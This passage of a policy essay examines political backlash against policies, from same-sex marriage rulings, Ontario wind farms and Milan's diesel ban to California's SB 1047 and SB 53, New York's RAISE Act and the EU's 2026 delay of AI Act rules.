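In a Massachusetts poll reported by The Advocate (2004) in February, 35 percent of respondents supported same-sex marriage and 53 percent opposed it, compared with 48 percent and 43 percent in an earlier poll. Support for civil unions had also fallen by seven points, and the pollster said there had "clearly been a backlash against the court ruling". The 13-point drop in support for same-sex marriage is large, but it rests on two polls in one state. The national evidence is broader. Polling Report's *Court Decisions and Trends in* includes more than fifty polls taken since 1988. Support for same-sex marriage rises slowly in these polls, apart from an interruption after *Lawrence* and *Goodridge*.

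Whether this was a mass opinion backlash depends on how long a loss of support must last to count as "enduring." This one lasted two years, which is short in the life of a movement, but the period included a presidential election, and in 2004 voters in 13 states approved constitutional amendments against same-sex marriage. The amendments stayed in force for roughly a decade, long after opinion had recovered. A temporary loss of support can therefore do lasting damage if opponents use it to pass something that is hard to repeal.

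In June 2003, the month of the *Lawrence* decision, the most prominent leaders of the Christian right met to form what became the Arlington Group. It eventually brought together about 70 religious organizations, and Bishin and colleagues describe how it planned the state marriage amendments and worked closely with President George W. Bush's reelection campaign. News coverage of *Lawrence* also focused on what the ruling might mean for same-sex marriage, a much less popular cause than privacy. The public's reaction and the leaders' campaign happened at the same time, so polls alone can't separate them. The leaders may have caused some of the hostility that the polls recorded.

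It is also possible that the public reacts to an issue mainly while it is new. In 2003 many Americans had never thought much about same-sex marriage, but by 2013 most had heard the arguments for ten years. Bishin and colleagues say that survey data from earlier periods rule this explanation out. That seems too strong given what Persily, Egan and Wallsten found for 2003 to 2005, unless a reaction that eventually fades doesn't count as backlash.

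The same dispute has started again over transgender people, whose legal protections expanded quickly and have since come under attack at every level of government. The University of Michigan Press' *A Decade Since The Remarkable Rise of Transgender Rights* (2025) considers whether this was a grassroots reaction and notes that research on gay rights gives reason to doubt it. Jones and Brewer, whom Bishin and colleagues cite, found that attitudes toward transgender people changed as party leaders divided over the issue. If leaders can change opinion, a change in opinion does not prove that the public reacted first.

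### Wind turbines in Ontario

The gay rights studies concern policies that left most opponents no worse off in any way they could measure. Voters behave differently when they can see that a policy makes them worse off.

In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law that guaranteed good prices for renewable energy and stopped local authorities from blocking wind farms. Companies built turbines wherever the wind was strong and a landowner would sign. Because communities could not refuse turbines, Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, could measure how turbines affected votes. In most places, communities that get wind farms differ politically from those that manage to refuse them, which makes the effect of the turbines hard to isolate.

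Stokes collected results from the 2003, 2007 and 2011 elections for 6,186 precincts, each with about 350 voters. By 2011 developers had proposed turbines in 184 of them, and turbines were running in 52. She compared how the Liberal vote changed in precincts with and without turbines. A proposed turbine reduced the Liberal vote by about 4 or 5 percentage points, and a working turbine reduced it by 8 to 10. The effect disappeared beyond three kilometers. As a check, she used wind strength to predict where developers would want to build, since the wind doesn't depend on how people vote. This method gave a loss of about 8 points near proposed turbines.

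Voters also blamed the politicians responsible for the policy. The federal Liberal Party had no say over it, and its vote near turbines fell by only one or two points. Most of the provincial losses came from voters switching parties, although turnout also rose by about two points where developers had proposed a turbine.

Organizers were active here too, with more than 50 groups campaigning against wind power. By 2011, every district with a turbine had at least one. Both main opposition parties promised to end the policy. The groups put up signs throughout their communities and the parties campaigned across the province, but the Liberals' losses stopped three kilometers from the turbines. If leaders had stirred up the anger by themselves, it should have spread more widely. The groups may have worked hardest near the turbines, so the pattern isn't conclusive, but it suggests that people reacted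 mainly to turbines going up near their homes.

Stokes estimates that turbines lost the Liberals about 6,050 votes across the province and may not have changed the result in any district. In a 2010 poll, 90 percent of Ontarians had supported wind energy in their region. But the Liberals lost their majority by one seat, newspapers blamed the turbines, and in 2012 the government froze the policy. A few thousand angry voters living near the same few sites had more influence on policy than a large majority that liked wind power but did not think about it much. In parts of the United States, however, Democratic candidates have done better where developers built turbines.

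### Diesel cars in Milan

Wind farms affect whole neighborhoods, but a ban on certain cars affects only some residents of a neighborhood. In July 2018 Milan's center-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced a weekday ban on the most polluting vehicles in Area B, where 97 percent of the city's residents live. The League (Lega), a right-wing populist party, collected signatures against the ban and called it the work of an out-of-touch left.

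Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners in January 2021. They focused on 293 people who owned a diesel car in the Euro 4 emissions class when Sala announced the ban. Those cars lost access to the zone, while gasoline cars of the same class and newer diesel cars kept it.

People who buy diesel cars may differ from people who buy gasoline ones, for example by driving more. To account for this, the researchers measured the voting gap between owners of diesel and gasoline Euro 4 cars, then subtracted the same gap among owners of newer Euro 5 cars, none of which the city had banned. They estimated that the ban made owners of banned cars 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the League in the May 2019 European Parliament election.

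The typical owner reported losing €3,750, about 17 percent of a median resident's yearly income. The ban on these cars began only in October 2019, five months after the election, so owners were reacting to a loss they expected.

The affected drivers had not turned against environmental policy, as their views on green issues were about the same as other drivers', or even slightly greener. They seem to have resented the mayor for putting most of the cost on them. Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely than unaffected drivers to support the League. This suggests that compensation may help prevent a backlash, but the researchers warn that the link may not be causal, because residents had to apply for the money and some received it only after the election.

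The study is also limited because it relies on people remembering in 2021 how they had voted in 2019, and the League's vote was growing quickly all over Italy in those years. It doesn't show whether the mayor's party lost votes overall because of the ban, since residents who enjoyed cleaner air may have rewarded the party. Milan had about 34,300 diesel cars of the banned Euro 4 class. Even if each had an owner who voted, an effect of 13.5 points would be about 4,600 votes.

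Everyone in the city could hear the League's criticism of Area B, and it swayed the people who stood to lose money. But those people also needed a party to vote for. Most of the new League voters had not previously supported any of the main parties. Without a party that opposed the ban, many might have stayed home or voted as before, and the mayor's opponents would have gained little from their anger.

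### Personal costs and symbolic threats

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Only the work on 2003 to 2005 found that people changed their minds about the underlying issue. Iowans were not becoming more hostile to same-sex marriage when they removed the justices, and Milan's diesel owners still cared about the environment. In each place people changed how they voted, or whether they filled in the back of the ballot, which a survey of attitudes would not show.

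The studies also differ in whom they observe. Bishin and colleagues surveyed a broad public in which few people had anything tangible to lose. Stokes and Colantone's team each compared people who had lost something with similar people who had not. If Colantone's team had polled all of Milan, the diesel owners would have been a small part of the sample and their shift hard to see.

How directly a policy affects its opponents explains much of the remaining variation. People who live near a wind turbine see it from their windows, so they need little help to notice the policy. When two men marry in Des Moines, nothing changes for an evangelical family a hundred miles away. The family may still feel strongly that the law is wrong, but someone has to keep reminding them of the issue and tell them what to do about it. Reactions to symbolic threats should therefore depend more on leaders, churches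 and national organizations, and should be easier to start far from where the policy applies.

This division is not perfect. After *Lawrence* and *Goodridge*, support for gay rights fell quickly across the country among people who had lost nothing material. Some policies also impose both kinds of loss. A driver in Milan could resent the expense and also feel that a wealthy city government looked down on people like him, which is roughly what the League told him. Still, the distinction gives a movement some idea of what reaction to expect. A movement whose policy will cost identifiable people money should expect some of them to change their votes, whoever leads the opposition. If the policy offends people without costing them money, the movement should watch the organizations that already speak for them.

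### What this suggests for AI regulation

Most proposed safety rules for advanced AI would have very little direct effect on voters. If a law makes developers test their most capable models and report serious accidents, a handful of companies pay for it. Voters don't lose their cars or have wind turbines built near their homes. Such a rule also does not obviously offend anyone's religion or identity, though politicians could try to tie it to something like national pride or free speech. On this evidence, one would expect companies and investors to organize against the law and most voters not to react unless somebody gave them a reason.

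That would make the campaign finance test much less useful than it was in Iowa. When a law's costs fall on a few rich firms, those firms will give nearly all the money to oppose it, in large amounts, whatever the public thinks.

Some AI rules would be more like Milan's ban. If a law took away a tool that people already used at work, or made it much more expensive, they would notice at once and know whom to blame. As more people come to depend on AI, more could lose something in this way. Milan's experience suggests that lawmakers could limit the damage by compensating those users or ensuring they had an alternative. It also suggests that the losers would matter most if an opposition party took up their cause.

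Even so, opponents of a law may not need many voters. After losing about 6,000 votes over a policy that most of the province liked, Ontario's government froze it for fear of losing more. A well-funded industry could try to create the same fear by spending heavily against one or two of a bill's sponsors, even if voters removed them for other reasons.

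## Did SB 1047 provoke its own opposition?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Both chambers of the California legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Because the bill never took effect, the case can show how opponents react when a movement threatens to win, but not how they or the public react to living under the law.

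### What the bill required

The first version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform as well as such a model. No such model was public yet, and the bill's sponsors estimated that training one would cost at least $100 million. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the first hearing, a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. Hazardous capabilities included the ability to help someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

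A developer that couldn't rule this out could still train the model, but it needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

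Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a nonprofit that organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice organizes young people around the harms of AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted the state to build a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and the bill included a plan for one.

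A few very rich companies would bear nearly all the costs, so on Patashnik's account the bill was likely to meet organized opposition.

### When each opponent entered

- February 7: Wiener introduced the bill, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).
- April 2: The Senate Judiciary Committee held the first hearing. Its staff listed 41 supporters and nine opponents. All nine opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, and they had objected before any legislator voted. The committee passed the bill that week, as CalChamber (2024) reported to its members.
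- May: The full Senate passed the bill 32–1. Defenders of open-source software spoke against it at a symposium where Newsom also warned lawmakers not to overregulate, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*.
- June: Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill would deter innovation. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked it on a podcast. For a hearing on June 18, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed 39 supporters and 19 outright opponents.
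- July: The lobbying had reached "a crescendo over the past few weeks", Fortune (2024) reported in the middle of the month. The AI developer Anthropic told Wiener that it could not support the bill without amendments.
- Early August: In a single week, a prominent computer scientist criticized the bill in a Fortune commentary, the senior Democrat on the House science committee wrote against it, and so did AI researchers from nine California campuses, according to CalChamber. By the middle of the month Google had also written to lawmakers.
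- August 15: Eight of California's Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom against the bill, which the Assembly had not yet passed.
- August 21: OpenAI came out against the bill. In its letter, Fortune reported, the company argued that regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave California.
- August 28 and 29: The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the Senate approved the amended version 29–9.

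The bill's opponents before the Senate vote in May were fairly distinct from those who joined after it. The early registered opponents were associations whose job is to watch every bill that might affect their members. The large AI companies, a leading venture firm, the academics and the members of Congress joined after the vote. In April, supporters had outnumbered opponents by more than four to one. By the end, more than 150 organizations and individuals had come out against the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally cited by Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

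These counts overstate how many groups decided independently to oppose the bill. The June list includes the Flasher Barricade Association, the California Land Title Association and a group representing fuel retailers, none of which planned to train an AI model. CalChamber was writing on behalf of a coalition, and such groups had probably just agreed to add their names. (The supporters' list was also padded, for example with a student club at Harvard.) But the coalition did grow, and much of the growth came from people who didn't usually sign letters about state bills.

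### Would they have come anyway?

Opponents organized more as the bill advanced, as Meyer and Staggenborg would predict. It's less clear that the bill's progress turned anyone into an opponent.

Google and Meta belong to several of the trade associations that objected in April, so their letters that summer may show only that they had stopped relying on those associations to object for them. This fits the cost-benefit account well enough. Adding a name to a coalition letter takes very little effort and makes sense even if a bill will probably die, whereas a company that attacks a safety bill under its own name risks some embarrassment and will wait until it has to. On this reading, the 32–1 vote led existing opponents to do more and to do it openly.

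The legislative calendar would have produced some of the same pattern, because California's legislature had to finish by August 31 and lobbying intensifies as a deadline approaches. Any bill still alive in August has already succeeded at earlier stages, so it is hard to separate the effect of success from the effect of the deadline.

The industry was also building its presence in Sacramento for other reasons, so some of its lobbying would have happened even without SB 1047. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there in the spring of 2024, according to KQED, and technology companies lobbied that year against a separate bill on discrimination by AI systems. Meta and Snap fought a third bill, which would have fined social media companies for harming children. That bill had won unanimous votes, but its sponsor shelved it after amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations.

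Venture capital is the best candidate for opposition that SB 1047 itself created. The fight "activated the venture capital industry", in the words of Pluribus News, and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said investors had mobilized a network of AI companies against it. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbying firm led by Jason Kinney, a friend of Newsom's, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. (The firm said it kept Kinney's work for Newsom separate from its clients.)

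These investors kept organizing after they won. In 2025, a newer group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the American Innovators Network, was lobbying on other California AI bills, according to a Tech Policy Press podcast. If the movement's victories were all that drove its opponents, they should have relaxed after the veto. Their support for a standing organization suggests that they were responding to the prospect of AI regulation in general, which one veto did not remove.

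### How much was right in the objections?

Supporters of the bill tend to attribute the opposition to money and dishonesty. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accuses Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and others of making false claims about the bill, and notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments that they would do much of what the bill required. Some of the claims were false. Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, but the bill's perjury provision covered only lying to the state about a model's safety.

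But several objections were sound, and the strongest concerned open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and modify it. Users had downloaded Meta's open model, Llama, more than 300 million times. Meta argued that companies would stop releasing open models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, compared holding developers responsible to forbidding anyone to produce raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

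Amendments in June dealt with one version of this complaint by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that developers controlled. They would not have had to build a kill switch into software that others had already downloaded, and Transformer is right that critics who kept saying otherwise were wrong.

The amendments did less about liability for modified copies. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model unless whoever modified it had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The Assembly committee's staff, who otherwise defended the bill, doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across all modifications below that threshold. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's own guidance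 implied that a model's behavior begins to change after about 200,000 more. Someone could therefore start to change a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth as much text as it was originally trained on, and the original developer would still be liable for the result. The committee's remedy was to let the new state office adjust the threshold from 2027.

The final bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophic harm, not to guarantee that none would occur. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that the common law already expects this care of AI developers, as it does of other companies, so the bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. But it would also have let the state act against a company that refused to test an advanced model, whereas the common law mainly compensates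 people after they are hurt. A company releasing open weights still could not have been sure what a court would consider reasonable.

CalChamber also complained, correctly, that the original bill made developers certify a model's safety before training it, when they could learn whether it was safe only by training and testing it. The committee's staff agreed that this was confusing and removed the provision.

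The eight members of Congress argued that the science of testing AI models was still at an early stage, so the law would rest on standards that did not exist yet. They also thought it neglected existing harms, such as disinformation and sexual deepfakes. The first point was a reasonable worry about mandatory audits, since auditors need standards to apply. Supporters replied that a legal requirement would help standards develop. The second point is weaker because other bills could deal with deepfakes, and Newsom signed some of them that month.

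Opponents also argued that a national problem needs national rules. The trade associations said in April that a patchwork of state laws would add to developers' burdens without making anyone much safer. They pointed out that an executive order by President Joe Biden already required companies to report the training of the most powerful models to the federal government and share their safety tests with it. OpenAI's late letter relied so heavily on this argument that, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from the senator's office, it did not criticize any provision of the bill.

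A federal law would have been better on most counts, including for the bill's supporters. But Congress had not passed one, and Wiener warned that summer that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Companies that asked California to leave AI regulation to the federal government were, intentionally or not, asking for no binding rules for the time being.

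CalChamber had a financial interest in finding flaws in SB 1047, but some of the flaws it found were real, and the bill's supporters then fixed them.

### What the amendments bought

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and the changes before its final passage removed the proposed oversight division. He told KQED he had accepted changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while the state faced a large budget deficit, but that he would not agree to anything that made it weak.

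Anthropic had asked for many of these changes, and it then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also endorsed the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture firms stayed opposed. Some critics on the other side decided that the bill was now too weak to be worth having. Writers in Tech Policy Press feared that legislators would pass the diluted version, think they had dealt with AI, and ignore it for years.

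So concessions won over one large developer out of at least four that had objected. They would probably have won over more if the opponents had mainly minded the cost of complying. More than 130 startup founders also signed the letter against the bill, even though it exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. Some may have believed the claim about jail. Others built their products on open models like Llama and had good reason to care whether Meta kept releasing them. And some probably objected to regulating AI models at all, which no exemption could have changed. Andreessen Horowitz's cofounder Marc Andreessen didn't seem to have compliance costs in mind when he thanked Newsom after the veto for siding with economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

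### Did the opposition cause the veto?

The campaign does not seem to have swayed the legislature much. Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, but the bill still passed by more than three to one. Opponents then needed to persuade only the governor, who could veto it.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He said it would apply strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky, and would miss smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

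Scott Alexander, who told the supporters' side in Astral Codex Ten, finds this absurd. No opponent had asked for tougher rules on small models, and Newsom had no plan to propose any. Alexander also thinks that regulating uses rather than models would do nothing about terrorists, who are unlikely to follow California's rules when they adapt a model to make weapons. That is a good reply to Newsom's case for regulating uses, but his objection to the computing threshold has some merit, because computing power is a crude measure of danger. The Assembly committee's staff had warned that models below the threshold might one day be capable of critical harms, while those above it might be harmless.

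Alexander and Transformer attribute the veto to Newsom's donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. The evidence that donors swayed Newsom is circumstantial and comes from people who had just lost, some of them anonymous. Newsom had also sounded doubtful about heavy regulation in May, before most of the famous opponents appeared. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, predicted the veto, reasoning that Newsom saw the technology industry as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy. If he did, he might have vetoed the bill without any campaign against it.

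Newsom gave some support to the view that lobbying mattered. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes an interview before the veto in which he called SB 1047 the kind of bill where the decision depends on how persuasive the last caller was. The opposition probably did not create his doubts, but he was evidently open to lobbying.

There is no sign that he was following a change in public opinion. Californians supported the bill by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording both sides helped write. Elites led the fight on both sides, and most voters paid little or no attention.

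### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to work on better rules with leading researchers, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The resulting working group published recommendations, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on them. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

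New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025. That version, which was closer to SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it to match California's law.

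| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | RAISE Act, after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
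| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of computing power for training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

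The two surviving laws mostly require disclosure. They make a company say what it will do about catastrophic risks and punish it for not doing so, but largely let it decide what the plan contains. SB 1047 would also have made the company answerable if its precautions were unreasonable. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the bill's largest penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

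Opponents fought SB 53 too, though less fiercely. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed two outright opponents, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, compared with 19 for SB 1047 at the same stage a year earlier. CalChamber and its coalition were "opposed unless amended", meaning they were willing to bargain. OpenAI, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 53 when it reached Newsom, and again asked for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic supported it. Newsom's office had helped shape the last amendments, which must have made another veto look unlikely and a campaign for one less worthwhile.

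The opponents still won substantial concessions by bargaining. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that legislators added mandatory audits in July over the industry's objections. By September, legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they made these changes to address the opponents' concerns.

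In New York the industry gained even more at the end, when the rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Even so, when the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, a political group funded by AI investors and executives announced that it would spend against him.

### Did the defeat cost the cause?

The veto set the safety movement back roughly a year, and the movement lost the parts of SB 1047, as passed by the legislature in 2024, that the industry had objected to most. Neither California nor New York now requires audits or a means of shutting models down, and neither law contains a general duty of reasonable care.

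But SB 1047 never became law, and the movement has more regulation in place now than before Wiener introduced the bill. In 2023 no American state required frontier developers to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous incident. California does now, and New York is about to. The next bill was milder than SB 1047, although some of SB 1047's supporters had warned the industry when it failed that the next one would come from harsher critics of technology and be much worse for the industry. The new bill was closer to the advice of Dean Ball, a writer who had opposed SB 1047 and suggested splitting it into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

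The defeat may have made SB 53 easier to pass. By then the governor had committed himself in writing to some kind of safety law, his own experts had recommended what went into it, and two years of argument had shown which provisions companies could tolerate. But Wiener might have got much the same law in 2024 if he had started with a narrower bill. Kohler and Klaus say SB 1047 attracted so much opposition partly because its first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that it didn't need. If they are right, some of the opposition was a reaction to the drafting, and the movement could have avoided that part without asking for much less.

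The smaller reaction to SB 53 fits Patashnik's view that lawmakers can reduce opposition by changing who bears a law's burdens and how heavy they are. It fits less well with the idea that success alone provokes opponents, since SB 53 came closer to success than SB 1047 did but drew less opposition. However, by 2025 industry opponents of state regulation were also asking the federal government to override such laws altogether, so some of the effort that went into stopping SB 1047 may have shifted to Washington.

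## Why did the EU delay parts of the AI Act after passing it?

The European Union's AI Act, unlike SB 1047, became law, so it can show what opponents do after losing the vote. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, passed it in 2024, and it entered into force that August. In the summer of 2026, Parliament and the Council postponed its rules for high-risk AI, less than a week before many of those rules were due to take effect.

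### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*. It bans the worst practices, such as social scoring and using AI to read the emotions of workers or students. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to manage the risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, like software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as surgical robots. The third level carries only transparency duties. For example, companies that offer image generators have to mark the output as artificial. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, which carries no duties.

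A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, explains that Parliament and the Council added this chapter to the Commission's draft. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

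These rules apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, and those for high-risk products a year later. The schedule gave companies time to prepare, but it also gave opponents who had failed to stop the high-risk rules two or three more years to fight them.

### Who asked for a delay?

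Companies were organizing against the Act while it was still a draft. In the *Open Letter EU AI Act*, business leaders asked European politicians to revise the text, citing competitiveness. After the Act passed, one signatory, Daniel Abbou of the German AI Association, also signed the best-known letter asking for a delay.

Soon after the Act became law, EU leaders began to worry more about the economy. In 2024, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that listed the AI Act among the laws creating uncertainty for companies, according to Board Agenda's *Draghi calls for a pause on EU AI Act* (2025). That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*.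 They cover subjects including farming, chemicals, defense and cars.

In February 2025 the new American vice president, JD Vance, also attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). The same month, at a summit in Paris, more than 60 European companies launched the EU AI Champions Initiative, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. They set it up to promote the use of AI in European industry and only later used it to oppose the Act's timetable.

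More calls for a delay came in June. Poland, which then chaired the Council's meetings, suggested that the EU "stop the clock" on the Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU had already done this with rules on companies' environmental and social responsibilities. Sweden and Czechia also wanted more time. Startups and investors, including the AI video company Synthesia, asked for a pause in a public letter, according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. The Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reports.

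On July 3, 46 heads of companies and associations wrote through the EU AI Champions Initiative to ask for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They included the leaders of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and the French AI developer Mistral. The Commission refused and said the deadlines were legally binding, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. On July 9, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), signed by 43 consumer, labor and digital rights groups, opposed any delay.

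The Commission changed its position within five months. In September, Draghi said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025) that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" but that the high-risk stage should wait until its drawbacks were better understood. By mid-November, Germany and France had both called for a one-year delay, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. On November 19, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act.

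Negotiators expected to agree on the amendments in late April 2026 but missed that date because they disagreed over which products should stay under the Act, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on June 29. The amendments entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

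### What changed and what stayed

The details are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amends the Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Original rule | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | Banned since February 2025 | No change |
| "Nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
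| Duties for general-purpose models | In effect since August 2025 | No change |
| Marking AI-generated content | From August 2, 2026 | Same date for new systems; December 2, 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | Under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add similar requirements by August 2028 |
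| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure that staff know enough | Companies must support staff in learning, with no set level |

Several smaller changes also favor companies. Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts may be able to skip some of the Act's requirements where the law on their product already gives equal protection. The amendments narrow the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. Mid-sized companies get some of the simpler paperwork that the Act had reserved for small ones.

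Other changes make the law stricter. One bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies to tools made for this purpose, and to general image generators if users can easily make such material with them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Legislators added it after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

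The Commission's AI Office also gained power over the largest developers. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a product based on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office, rather than 27 national authorities, now supervises the product in most cases. It can inspect the company's offices, seal its records and impose fines.

### Why did legislators agree to a delay?

In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union attributes the delay to late preparation. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Without them, a company has to work out for itself how the law's general wording applies to its product, and may get it wrong. In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and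 by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many national authorities were also late.

This is a good reason for some delay, and large companies were not the only ones to give it. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a letter hosted by an association of small technology firms, warned that most standards would arrive too late. The groups that signed EDRi's letter replied that industry was mainly responsible for the lateness, because companies have so much influence in the committees that write the standards. If they are right, companies were asking for relief from a problem they had helped to cause. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards appeared. That would have rewarded any company that slowed the standards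 down. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, which removes the reward unless companies expect another postponement.

The outcome for general-purpose models also suggests that the missing standards mattered. The July letter asked for a pause in both sets of rules, and Meta later asked the Commission to pause the whole Act. The rules for general-purpose models still took effect on time and remained in place after the 2026 amendments. These models had no harmonized standards either, but the Commission had a code of practice for them, which most major developers signed. Timing partly explains why the rules were not paused, since the July letter came only a month before they took effect, too late for the EU to change the law. But the EU had time to suspend them in 2026 and did not.

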